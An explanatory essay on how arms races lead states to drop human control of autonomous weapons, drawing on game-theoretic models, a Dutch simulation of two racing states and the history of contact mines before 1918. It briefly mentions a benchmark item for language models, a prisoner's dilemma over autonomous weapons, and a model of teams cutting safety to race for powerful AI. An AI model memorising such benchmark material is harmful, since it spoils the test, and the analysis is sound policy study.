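# Giving up human control of weapons: how arms races push states to approve autonomous weapons

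## What human control of a weapon is, and why a state that is behind might give some up

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A few such weapons have existed for decades, and cheap drones and better image-recognition software have made many more practical. Governments have discussed limits on them at the United Nations since 2014, and about thirty countries have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress. No ban exists, partly because governments disagree about the ethics and the law, and partly because of military competition. A government that thinks it is falling behind a rival may decide that having a human approve each strike is a handicap, and stop requiring it. Its rival then has to decide whether to do the same.

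### Who selects the target

Many writers on the subject borrow their definitions from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). These definitions depend on the human's role in choosing targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon strikes only targets that a human has selected, though it may steer itself to them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes). In earlier versions, an operator did most of the flying and handed control to the onboard software only for the final dive. The software could keep pursuing the chosen target even if the radio link failed.

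An autonomous weapon finds its own target. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it without an operator having to point out the radar.

An operator-supervised weapon is also autonomous, but a human watches it and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Ship- and trailer-mounted defences that shoot down incoming missiles or mortar shells work this way when a crew supervises them. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, prefer to call these defences precursors of autonomous weapons, because they fire at objects and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. The American definition does not exclude weapons on those grounds.

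Orders and settings often decide which category a weapon falls into. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in while the drone carries out the whole mission. But its chief executive told an interviewer in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. As Just Security points out, the military is then running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Altmann and Sauer think the difference could be just a checkbox on a screen, and that the two versions would look identical from the outside. In an arms race, a state can therefore drop control quickly without building anything new, and its rival can only guess whether it has done so.

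It can even be hard to tell whether a human selected a target. Under the American directive, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets.

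### Control in the moment and control in advance

People can control a weapon in the moment, by deciding on a particular strike or having the power to stop it. They can also control it in advance, by putting it through testing, legal review and official approval before troops receive it. The American directive, for instance, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

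Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that control in advance can provide much of the control that morality and law require when machines act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay attentive. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients who can still make decisions record which treatment they want later. Commanders would similarly slow a weapon's fast decisions down in simulation, work through them one at a time with experts, and write down what the weapon may do. On this view, careful deliberation has to happen before the fighting because it cannot go faster than people can think.

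Both kinds of control are weaker than they look on paper. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, recall that humans held the final authority to fire in both cases but trusted the system's wrong signals, a habit known as automation bias. The presence of a human operator is therefore weak evidence of control. Testing is also limited, because it covers only situations that somebody thought to test. Altmann and Sauer hold that no military can test in advance how its swarm will interact with an enemy's, because neither side knows the other's software.

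The two kinds of control can partly replace each other. A military that removes human control over individual strikes can make up for some of the loss with stricter testing. But a military in a hurry has reason to cut testing too, which leaves nothing to make up for the loss.

### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners and some governments want a rule that every weapon must stay under "meaningful human control". In the philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 formulation, quoted by Devitt, whoever decides on a lethal strike must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to step in and switch them off. It also wants a ban on those that target people.

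States have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" means, partly because nobody has fixed how many seconds of thought, or how much information on a screen, would be enough to make control meaningful. The United States prefers the term "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 white paper, the US government described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since the right level differs between weapons and between battlefields. The Congressional Research Service explains that such judgment requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

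Under the American position, human control exercised before a weapon is used can be enough in some cases. The Red Cross position also requires that a person be able to intervene once the weapon is in use.

States' interests make the disagreement harder to settle. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that a binding rule is difficult because diplomats need new language for it, and because the military value of autonomy is hard to give up while arms control in general is failing. A strict definition might also cover air defences that armed forces already rely on. United Nations negotiators have tried the compromise "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

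### What control costs

First, human control requires people. In Ukraine, a strike with a single small drone takes three to six, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a report by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike. Software that selects targets could replace the pilot and perhaps the commander's decision. It would not prepare the explosive, so the reduction in crew is smaller than the headcount suggests, but it is still large for an army short of soldiers.

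Control in the moment also needs a radio link, which CSIS calls the tether. An enemy can cut it by jamming (radio interference), and hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can block it. Most drones then crash or drift off course. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that an enemy may also capture the link or use it to locate the drone. A halfway option is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target without a radio link. It defeats much of the jamming, and a human still selects the target. Jamming alone therefore does not force anyone to field autonomous weapons, but the case for them gets stronger when the enemy jams the whole route and the operator never sees the target.

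Human control also slows a weapon's reactions. Altmann and Sauer put the communication delay at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at up to a few minutes. That is too long against an incoming mortar shell, and it would also be too long in a fight between swarms. But the delay can be useful. They describe a crisis in which two swarms face each other at close range and one misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. A person with a minute to decide might notice the error.

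Control in advance takes time too, usually months. Engineers test the weapon under realistic conditions and retest it after software changes, and lawyers review it. In a war where the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, a weapon may be out of date before it is approved. A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on counter-drone systems, which are not necessarily autonomous, reflects the same concern about delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and asks lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

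### From a gap to a race

The argument that arms races erode human control runs in four steps.

1. A government comes to believe that a rival has, or soon will have, more weapons, better or faster ones, or more people to operate them. The gap need not be real.
2. The government looks for ways to close the gap and notices what human control costs in operators, radio links, seconds and months.
3. It gives some control up. It may let a weapon choose among targets, or field it after less testing.
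4. The rival now faces faster or more numerous weapons, feels less safe, and reduces its own control in turn.

The last step is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival feel less safe, so the rival arms in turn. Uncertainty makes the dilemma worse. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points to uncertainty about how powerful military AI weapons will be and how others intend to use them.

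Some officials have reasoned this way. In 2016 the American deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. A targeting manual that American officials approved in April 2026 warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Work's statement and the manual's warning are both conditional, and they come from the country with the world's largest military budget. They show that fear of falling behind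 can be enough to start the argument, but not whether anyone has acted on it.

A state that feels weaker may be more willing to give up human control of its weapons. Horowitz and colleagues argue that, with nuclear forces, a state confident that it could retaliate after a first strike has little to gain from risky automation, while an insecure state may accept the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which leaders who see a war as a fight for survival prefer a 10 percent chance of human extinction to a 99 percent chance of defeat. The percentages are hypothetical and the passage concerns superhuman AI, but these leaders also weigh the danger of the technology against the danger of losing.

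Falling behind does not always start a race to give up human control. A government may see control as an advantage, since weapons that act at machine speed can destroy their own side's forces before anyone steps in. Altmann and Sauer note that this danger gives militaries a self-interested reason to keep humans involved. The weaker side may also close the gap by adding operators, turning to allies, or relying more on nuclear weapons. The rival may respond with better jammers and nets instead of copying the weapon.

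### An illustrative game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Two states each choose whether to keep human control or drop it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one drops it, that state gains a military edge and gets 4 − *c*, while the other gets 0. If both drop it, the edge cancels out and each gets 2 − *c*. Here *c* is the loss a state expects from accidents and unlawful killings if it drops control.

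| *c* | Rival keeps control: payoff for keeping / dropping | Rival drops control: payoff for keeping / dropping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 / 3.5 | 0 / 1.5 | Both drop, and each ends at 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / 0.5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 2.5 | 3 / 1.5 | 0 / −0.5 | Both keep, and each ends at 3 |

At *c* = 0.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by dropping control whatever its rival does, but if both drop it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must choose whether to limit or accelerate autonomous weapons without knowing what the rival will do.

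At *c* = 1.5 each state keeps control if the other keeps it and drops control if the other drops it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about a race to build superintelligence rather than weapons, uses "trust dilemma" to mean a situation in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. At *c* = 1.5 neither state wants to break a promise to keep control if it expects the other to keep control too, so each only has to convince the other that it will. Promises are worthless without enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking them.

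The game changes at *c* = 1 and again at *c* = 2. Above 2, each state loses so much by dropping control that it keeps control even if its rival drops it.

If one state is behind, mutual restraint locks in its disadvantage, so restraint is worth only 2 to that state but still 3 to the stronger one. When *c* = 1.5, two equal states could both keep control. But if the stronger state keeps control, the weaker one gets 2.5 for giving it up and 2 for keeping it, so it gives up control. The stronger state then gets 0.5 if it follows and 0 if it doesn't, so it follows, and both end up with 0.5. The gap between the states is enough to remove the outcome in which both keep control, even though the weapons are the same and neither state has become more reckless.

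That result depends on timing. A weaker state that foresaw the response would compare 2 with 0.5 and hold back. It gains 0.5 in each month before the rival reacts and loses 1.5 in each month afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if its lead lasts more than three times as long as the aftermath it cares about. A government that fears defeat this year may not care much about the aftermath, and one that can hide what its software does may hope for a long lead. In peacetime, with rivals who watch each other closely, the state would lose more than it gained.

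*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race for a risky technology, taking account of time and relative position. In this model too, being behind is not enough to make a state cut corners on safety. The lagging state does so when hostility is high and it is fairly close to the leader. If hostility is moderate, or if the state is not very capable, it waits unless it catches up. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because states then take more risks with it. The same is true in the small game. If a more reliable weapon lowers *c* from 2.5 to 0.5, each state's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5.

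The game also leaves out uncertainty. Neither state can see whether the other has kept control, so each acts on a guess. For two equal states and a *c* between 1 and 2, a state should keep control only if it thinks the chance that its rival will give up control is below *c* − 1. At *c* = 1.5 that threshold is one half. At *c* = 1.1, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough to make the state give up control too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage brings a much better chance of victory.

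This account also leaves out other states. Target-selection software is easy to copy or steal, so human control that two rivals give up may not return when their quarrel ends, and accidents may harm a third country that never joined the race.

The cost *c* includes only what a state expects to bear itself if it gives up control. Civilians whom its weapons kill by mistake count only to the extent that their deaths lead to prosecutions, lost allies or protest at home. Suppose the full cost is 2.5 and each state bears 0.5 of it. Both states would keep control if they counted the full cost, but because each counts only its own share, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both give up control.

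## A simulated race between a leading state and a rising one

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates two invented states building autonomous systems against each other for 30 years. Laura Wilmes developed the model for her master's thesis, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), which gives the settings in more detail. She did this work at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied scientific research, where Rob van Waas supervised her. The "autonomous systems" in the model are drones and ground robots with any degree of autonomy, so many would not be autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

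### How the model works

The leading state starts with an economy of $2 trillion to $20 trillion and 1,000 to 5,000 autonomous systems. The rising state starts with an economy of at most $2 trillion and 100 to 1,500 systems, but its economy grows by 5 to 10 percent a year, compared with 1 to 7 percent for the leader. The settings are ranges because nobody knows the right values, and each run of the simulation draws one value from every range.

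The two states then react to each other in a loop:

1. Each state estimates how many systems its rival has or is building. The estimate is three to nine months old and can be off by 25 percent in either direction.
2. The state decides how large a margin over the rival it wants. It wants a larger margin if the rival has better technology, more troops or more of other weapons.
3. It orders enough systems to reach that margin. They arrive after delays for approval and procurement, which can add up to several years.
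4. If the budget doesn't cover the order, the state buys fewer other weapons or spends a larger share of its national income on defence.
5. The rival notices the larger fleet and goes through the same steps.

This is the security dilemma as a feedback loop. The systems improve in quality, including autonomy, whatever the two states do, because civilian research is assumed to drive much of the progress.

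The model represents human control by the number of operators each system requires and how long they train. The leader initially requires 0.5 to 10 operators per system and trains them for one to five years. The rising state requires 0.01 to 2 and trains them for one to two years. Wilmes and van Waas describe this as a difference in ethical standards. A state that requires more operators per system can buy fewer systems with the same budget.

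Some of that handicap comes from pay rather than ethics, because the leader also pays each operator more, $50,000 to $250,000 against $10,000 to $100,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, operators cost the leader about $790,000 per system and the rising state about $55,000, a ratio of 14 to 1. The number of operators accounts for a factor of about five and pay for a factor of almost three. A rich country would face this pay gap with any weapon that needs a crew.

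The basic staffing requirement also stays the same throughout a run, so neither state can cut operators in response to its rival. The simulation can therefore estimate how much a state loses in an arms race by keeping human control, but it cannot show a state giving up control because of the race, or a rival following.

### What the runs produced

Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times. They counted a run as an arms race if at least one state's defence spending, as a share of national income, rose by more than 50 percent within five years, for example from 2 percent to just over 3 percent.

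About 40 percent of the runs produced a race, but the paper's abstract says that "most simulation runs lead to arms races". In about four fifths of the races, both states raised their spending that sharply, and in the rest only one did.

Races typically begin when a rising state that is far behind invests heavily to catch up. The leader does not worry much about the size of the rival's fleet while its own systems are clearly better. Once the rival's quality gets close, the leader starts buying in bulk, and the rival does the same. Races are more common when both states react quickly and when the rising state overestimates the leader's fleet. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, which raises the risk of an accident.

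To decide who won, Wilmes and van Waas multiplied the number of systems each state had in year 30 by their average effectiveness. The leader won 26 percent of the races and 50 percent of the runs without a race. It tended to lose races when it needed more operators than its rival, and to win them when it could procure systems faster.

The comparison does not show that racing itself halves the leader's chances, because the starting conditions that lead to a race can also affect who wins. In the runs with races, for example, the rising state's AI improves faster than usual, which would help it win even if no state's spending jumped.

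The 40 percent is also not a forecast, because Wilmes drew evenly from every range, so implausible combinations of values count as much as plausible ones. In about 29 percent of all runs, at least one state ended up spending more than 46 percent of its national income on defence, and all of those runs counted as races. Only about 15 percent of the remaining runs were races. Wilmes accepts that such spending is unrealistic but argues that the model is still useful for finding the conditions in which races start.

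### A limit on autonomy

Wilmes and van Waas then tested an agreement between the two states to limit how autonomous their systems can be. They used a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level one the human does everything without the computer's help. At level two the computer offers a full set of options. At level five it proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level nine it acts by itself and only sometimes informs the human, and at level ten it ignores the human.

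The agreement stopped both states at level five. A level-five weapon would be semi-autonomous, and Wilmes and van Waas regard this level as roughly what "meaningful human control" requires.

The table shows the results under this limit and the two other policies they tried. The last column is calculated here from the others.

| Policy | Runs with a race | Races the leader wins | Runs without a race the leader wins | All runs the leader wins |
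|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Both stop at level five | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Leader hinders the rising state | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

With the limit on autonomy, the leader wins only 12 percent of races. Wilmes and van Waas explain that the leader can no longer rely on better systems, so the two states compete on numbers. Less autonomous systems also need more operators, which costs the leader more. They conclude that the limit is bad for the leader and may even be counterproductive, because competition on numbers "exacerbates arms races". But in their table, races fall from 40 to 29 percent of runs with the limit.

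The leader wins a smaller share of the races, but fewer races occur, so its share of wins across all runs falls only from 40 to 38 percent.

The timing of the limit matters more. The paper's figures match the average of three versions that Wilmes tested in her thesis, with 1,000 runs each. When the limit applied from the first year, races fell to 24 percent of runs and the leader won about 40 percent of all runs, the same as with no limit. When it applied only after one state had reached level five, races fell to 32 percent and the leader won about 36 percent. In one such run the limit took effect in year 24, when AI was already good enough for level seven. Going by the table in the thesis, an early agreement would reduce races without reducing the leader's share of wins. The text of the thesis, however, puts that share under a limit at about a third, which does not fit the table.

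The simulated agreement also leaves the staffing difference in place. At the bottom of the rising state's range, one operator is responsible for a hundred systems, at least before the model adjusts for how autonomous they are. A person who must approve the actions of a hundred drones may have little time to consider any of them. A treaty that required time for deliberation would force the rising state to hire more operators, which would shrink the leader's disadvantage. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party could encourage the rising state to raise its standards, but they did not simulate an agreement that raised them.

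### Hindering the rival

The leader's best policy in the simulation was to obstruct the rising state. It could cut off the rival's funding for autonomous systems, its supply of components such as semiconductors, and its access to skilled researchers. When the leader used all of these measures, races fell to 10 percent of runs and the leader won 87 percent of all runs. When the rising state also obstructed the leader, there were no races, and the leader won 97 percent of runs because it kept its head start.

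These results depend on the generous assumptions that every measure succeeds, costs nothing and has no diplomatic consequences. Most of the effect also comes from the least realistic measure, cutting off funding, which alone reduced races to 14 percent of runs in Wilmes's thesis. Her main suggestion for how to do this is a disinformation campaign that turns the rival's public against "killer robots", which would be hard to carry out in a country with strict censorship. Restricting components and researchers, which is closer to the export controls that governments use, reduced races only to 35 percent of runs. The leader then won 18 percent of the races, fewer than with no policy.

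### Should the leader lower its standards?

Wilmes and van Waas conclude from the staffing results that if the leader's ethical standards seriously hold it back against a less constrained rival, "a reconsideration of those standards may be advisable". They add that the leader should weigh the effect on its reputation and on the race itself. This is close to the argument that states under competitive pressure should accept less human control.

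The simulation gives that advice little support, because human control in it requires money and training time for operators and brings almost no benefits. Each step up the autonomy scale makes a system more effective by the same amount, so going from level nine to level ten helps as much as going from level one to level two. Wilmes herself doubts that this is realistic.

The model does not include accidents, such as a system shooting down a friendly aircraft, killing civilians by mistake or setting off a war that neither side wanted. Wilmes left war out, so the weapons are never used. In the terms of the small game described earlier, the cost *c* of giving up control is zero, and a state that ignores that cost will always find that control is not worth keeping. Real governments do seem to consider it. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whose 2022 draft briefly discusses autonomous weapons,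 major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared terrible mistakes, including civilian deaths and accidental escalation.

Wilmes and van Waas compared runs in which the leader happened to need many operators with runs in which it needed few. They did not simulate a leader that lowers its standards, so their comparison leaves out how a rival would respond to that change.

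The simulated states also have no diplomacy, trade or allies, so their only peaceful response to a threat is to buy more weapons. This may make the races look harder to avoid than they are. Many of the simulation's values are estimates, including the number of operators per system, on which the result about human control depends. The experts Wilmes interviewed all worked in or around Dutch defence, and she notes that people from other countries or from peace organisations might have judged the threat differently.

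The model is more useful for showing what else a leader could change. In its results, a leader does better with faster procurement, which would not require removing people from decisions about strikes. Faster procurement has a drawback too if it cuts into the time for testing and legal review. The results also suggest that races are less likely when states react to each other more slowly, and an outside mediator might help slow them down.

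### When a narrow lead is dangerous

Other models focus on the danger of accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and suggests that the same reasoning applies to other technology races.

Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the technology first. The technology works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

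Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. How safe can the leader be without losing the race?

- To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower has to go below *s* − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
- If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader succeeds and 0 when there is a disaster, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
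- The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At that level the follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower would expect almost 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from holding back, so it would overtake. The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

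| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When the lead is narrow in the simulation, the leader causes the disaster. It gives up precautions because the team behind could do so. If the same is true of weapons, a state could give up human control even while ahead, if a rival were close enough to overtake it by doing so first.

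The percentages themselves should not be applied to autonomous weapons, because the model assumes a disaster is as bad as possible for everyone, while most drone accidents would harm a limited number of people. A smaller disaster would make the follower more willing to gamble, but it would also make each gamble less harmful.

The formula also casts doubt on the policy that worked best in the Dutch simulation. Obstructing a rival through sabotage and disinformation widens the lead, which should let the leader be more careful, but it is also likely to increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, putting everyone in more danger.

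More information can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the average lead is one third, so the average safety level is one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. But more information can also make the race safer because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up.

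### Laggards or near-equals?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states over multiple periods, so they can wait and learn, which is impossible in the single-round model of Armstrong and colleagues. In each period the states may gain technical knowledge, and they choose whether to field the technology or hold off. A state can also field a less capable version than its knowledge allows, which is safer because the state understands it better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and a disaster gives each state −1.

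A simplified version shows when a lagging state would gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it fields its weapon now, the race ends with probability *p*, because the weapon either works or causes a disaster. The probability of a disaster is *r*. Otherwise, the leader still wins. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and losing the race as a loss of *e*, the lagging state loses *e* by waiting and expects to lose *r* + (1 − *p*)*e* by gambling, so it gambles if *e* × *p* is greater than *r*.

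*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a disaster risk of 11 percent in one of its examples. At that risk, a laggard with *p* = 0.5 gambles once enmity exceeds 0.22. If its weapon is so poor that *p* is only 0.15, enmity has to exceed 0.73. The threshold is different in the full model, where waiting is worth more because the laggard might catch up. But that model still multiplies enmity by the effectiveness of the laggard's weapon, so an increase in either can partly make up for a decrease in the other.

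Rivals that are nearly equal have more reason to be careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare them to runners who are neck and neck near the end of a race and unlikely to cut a corner if they could be caught.

This seems to contradict the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which two equal teams take no precautions at all. The results differ because of what a state gains by catching up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that a state that catches up can field a weapon as capable as its old one with much less risk, 1 percent instead of 11 percent in the same example. Once the two states are level, each can also hope to be the first to master the technology completely. A tie is therefore safer than a gap under the conditions in which a laggard would gamble. Otherwise the gap is at least as safe. The same pattern appears when an accident harms only the state that caused it, which is a better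 assumption for a malfunctioning drone than a shared catastrophe.

For autonomous weapons, the answer may depend on how much time the states have. In peacetime, a state can keep testing its target-recognition software and wait to field it until it makes fewer mistakes, which supports the more optimistic view of near-equals. A state that expects to fight within months cannot wait for better software, so the single-round model is closer to its situation.

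Both models also assume that somebody wins the race for good. Superpower arms races have rarely worked this way, according to a Lawfare criticism of talk about an AI race between the United States and China. A new weapon gives only a temporary advantage, because other countries with the means to build it soon do. A temporary advantage gives a state less reason to take a risk on an unreliable weapon. The Dutch simulation has no point at which a state wins permanently, but it ends after 30 years with a winner, so it leaves out any later consequences for a state that spent heavily to be ahead in year 30.

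## Automatic sea mines, 1904 to 1918

Governments faced the choice in these models long before drones existed. By 1904 navies could lay mines that blew up any ship that touched them, and nobody decided on the strike or could stop it. In 1907 Britain, the strongest naval power, asked for strict limits on these mines, but Germany and several other countries resisted. Both sides laid huge numbers of them during the First World War.

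### How a contact mine works

Navies already had a mine that left a person in control, the observation mine. Electric wires connected it to the shore, and someone watching the water fired it when an enemy ship came near. In his 1909 legal commentary, *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, Higgins considers such mines harmless to peaceful shipping.

A moored contact mine needs no observer to set it off. It floats below the surface on a cable, held at a chosen depth by an anchor on the seabed. On many designs, soft metal horns stick out of the case. When a hull bends a horn, a glass tube inside it breaks and releases acid, which completes a battery, and the current sets off the charge. A drifting mine also explodes on contact, but it has no anchor, so it goes wherever the wind and current take it. A ship running from a stronger enemy could drop a few in its wake.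 A moored mine also starts to drift if its cable breaks.

People can control a contact mine only in advance, by deciding where and how deep to lay it, whom to warn and whether to build in a device that disarms it. The wire connecting an observation mine to its observer reaches only a limited distance from the shore, so a navy that wanted to mine waters ten or twenty miles out had to do without the observer.

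### The Russo-Japanese War

In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, and largely confined it to the harbour. Japanese crews then secretly mined the channels that Russian ships used, according to *Czarist Fleet in the Russo-Japanese War*. On 13 April one of these mines sank the flagship *Petropavlovsk*. The sinking killed Vice-Admiral Makarov and 662 of the crew, according to 1914-1918 Online's *Russo-Japanese War* (2021).

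A month later the Russian minelayer *Amur* laid 50 mines in the path of the blockading fleet. The Japanese battleships *Hatsuse* and *Yashima* struck them on 15 May and sank, so Japan lost a third of its battleships in one day.

The *Hatsuse* sank ten miles from Port Arthur, on the high seas, where neutral merchant ships had the right to sail. Admiral William Benson, the head of the US Navy, later collected the reactions in a memorandum, *Naval Mines* (1919). A British admiral had written that if the Russians had laid the mine there on purpose, it was "wholesale murder". An American law professor had objected that such mines struck neutrals and belligerents alike.

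Mines laid by Russia and Japan kept killing people after the war between them ended in 1905. Hundreds had broken loose or had never been anchored, and they drifted into the waters of China, which had been neutral in the war. In 1907 the Chinese delegate at The Hague put the deaths among his countrymen at 500 to 600. The number is an estimate because many fishing boats, junks and sampans had sunk with everyone aboard. His government still had to equip coastal vessels with gear to lift and destroy mines.

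Other navies took a brief interest in mines. In 1907 the US Navy asked Congress for money to turn cruisers into minelayers, according to the Naval Submarine League, which adds that naval officers had long looked down on the mine as a weapon for "second-rate nations". Around 1910 the US Navy took the mines off its battleships. The letter behind that decision, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925), called the mine "a purely defensive weapon".

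### What the delegates argued in 1907

At the Second Hague Peace Conference in the summer of 1907, Britain gave the committee on mines the strictest draft it received. The draft would have banned drifting mines and required moored mines to become harmless if they broke loose. Navies could have laid moored mines only in their own or the enemy's territorial waters, or up to ten miles off fortified military ports. Captain Ottley, who argued for the draft, did not object to mines wired to the shore. He said that if the waters off China had been as busy as the Straits of Dover or Gibraltar, the losses would have horrified the world.

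Britain also had the most to lose from mines, because its fleet would be blockading the enemy in a war with a weaker naval power. *The Second Hague Peace Conference*, a chapter in a history of British naval policy, finds that the Foreign Office deliberately used humanitarian arguments as cover for strategic aims.

Admiral Siegel of Germany answered that the limits would hurt the weaker side in two situations. A state under blockade has to place its mines near the blockading ships, which might be twenty miles or more from the coast, so mines restricted to territorial waters would be useless. And a weak force fleeing a stronger one might drop drifting mines to protect itself. By then the draft allowed drifting mines if they became harmless within an hour, which Siegel thought was too short for this. Germany wanted to permit mines throughout the "theatre of war", which it defined to include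 any waters where the presence or approach of the two sides' forces might lead to an operation.

The chief German delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, said that Germany had no wish to sow mines in every sea. He argued that law would lose respect if it contained rules that could not be followed in war, and that the conscience of naval officers was the best safeguard. The Spectator (1907) found "a world of significance" in his reservation that Germany would use such mines only in case of imperative necessity. He did, however, offer to ban drifting mines for five years. Fifteen delegations voted for this and nine against, but fourteen abstained and the committee did not adopt it.

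Captain Castiglia of Italy argued most openly on behalf of weak navies. He said that mines gave them a cheap defence and that a drifting mine might save a ship from a stronger pursuer. But he also thought the danger to neutrals required a limit. His delegation came up with the one-hour rule, which Japan also proposed and Britain accepted.

Some weak states wanted much tighter limits. Colombia proposed that states could use moored mines only to protect their own coasts, within cannon range, and China and Britain supported it. Germany and Austria-Hungary objected that nobody could reliably tell defence from attack. The proposal received 16 votes to 15, with six abstentions, short of the absolute majority the committee required. The rule keeping moored mines inside territorial waters also fell short, with 15 votes to 11 and ten abstentions.

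### What Convention VIII required

The table compares the British draft with the treaty the conference adopted, using the English text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

| Issue | British draft | Convention VIII (1907) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines | Total ban | Ban unless they become harmless within an hour |
| Moored mines that break loose | Must become harmless | Must become harmless, but states with older mines get an open-ended delay |
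| Where navies may lay moored mines | Territorial waters, or up to ten miles off military ports | No limit |
| Mines against trade | Ban on using them for a commercial blockade | Ban only if stopping trade is the "sole object" |

Under the one-hour rule, drifting mines must become harmless "one hour at most" after whoever laid them "ceases to control them". The rule allows a weapon to be out of human control but limits how long it may stay dangerous. It relies on a mechanism inside the mine, so control in advance has to make up for the lack of control once the mine is drifting.

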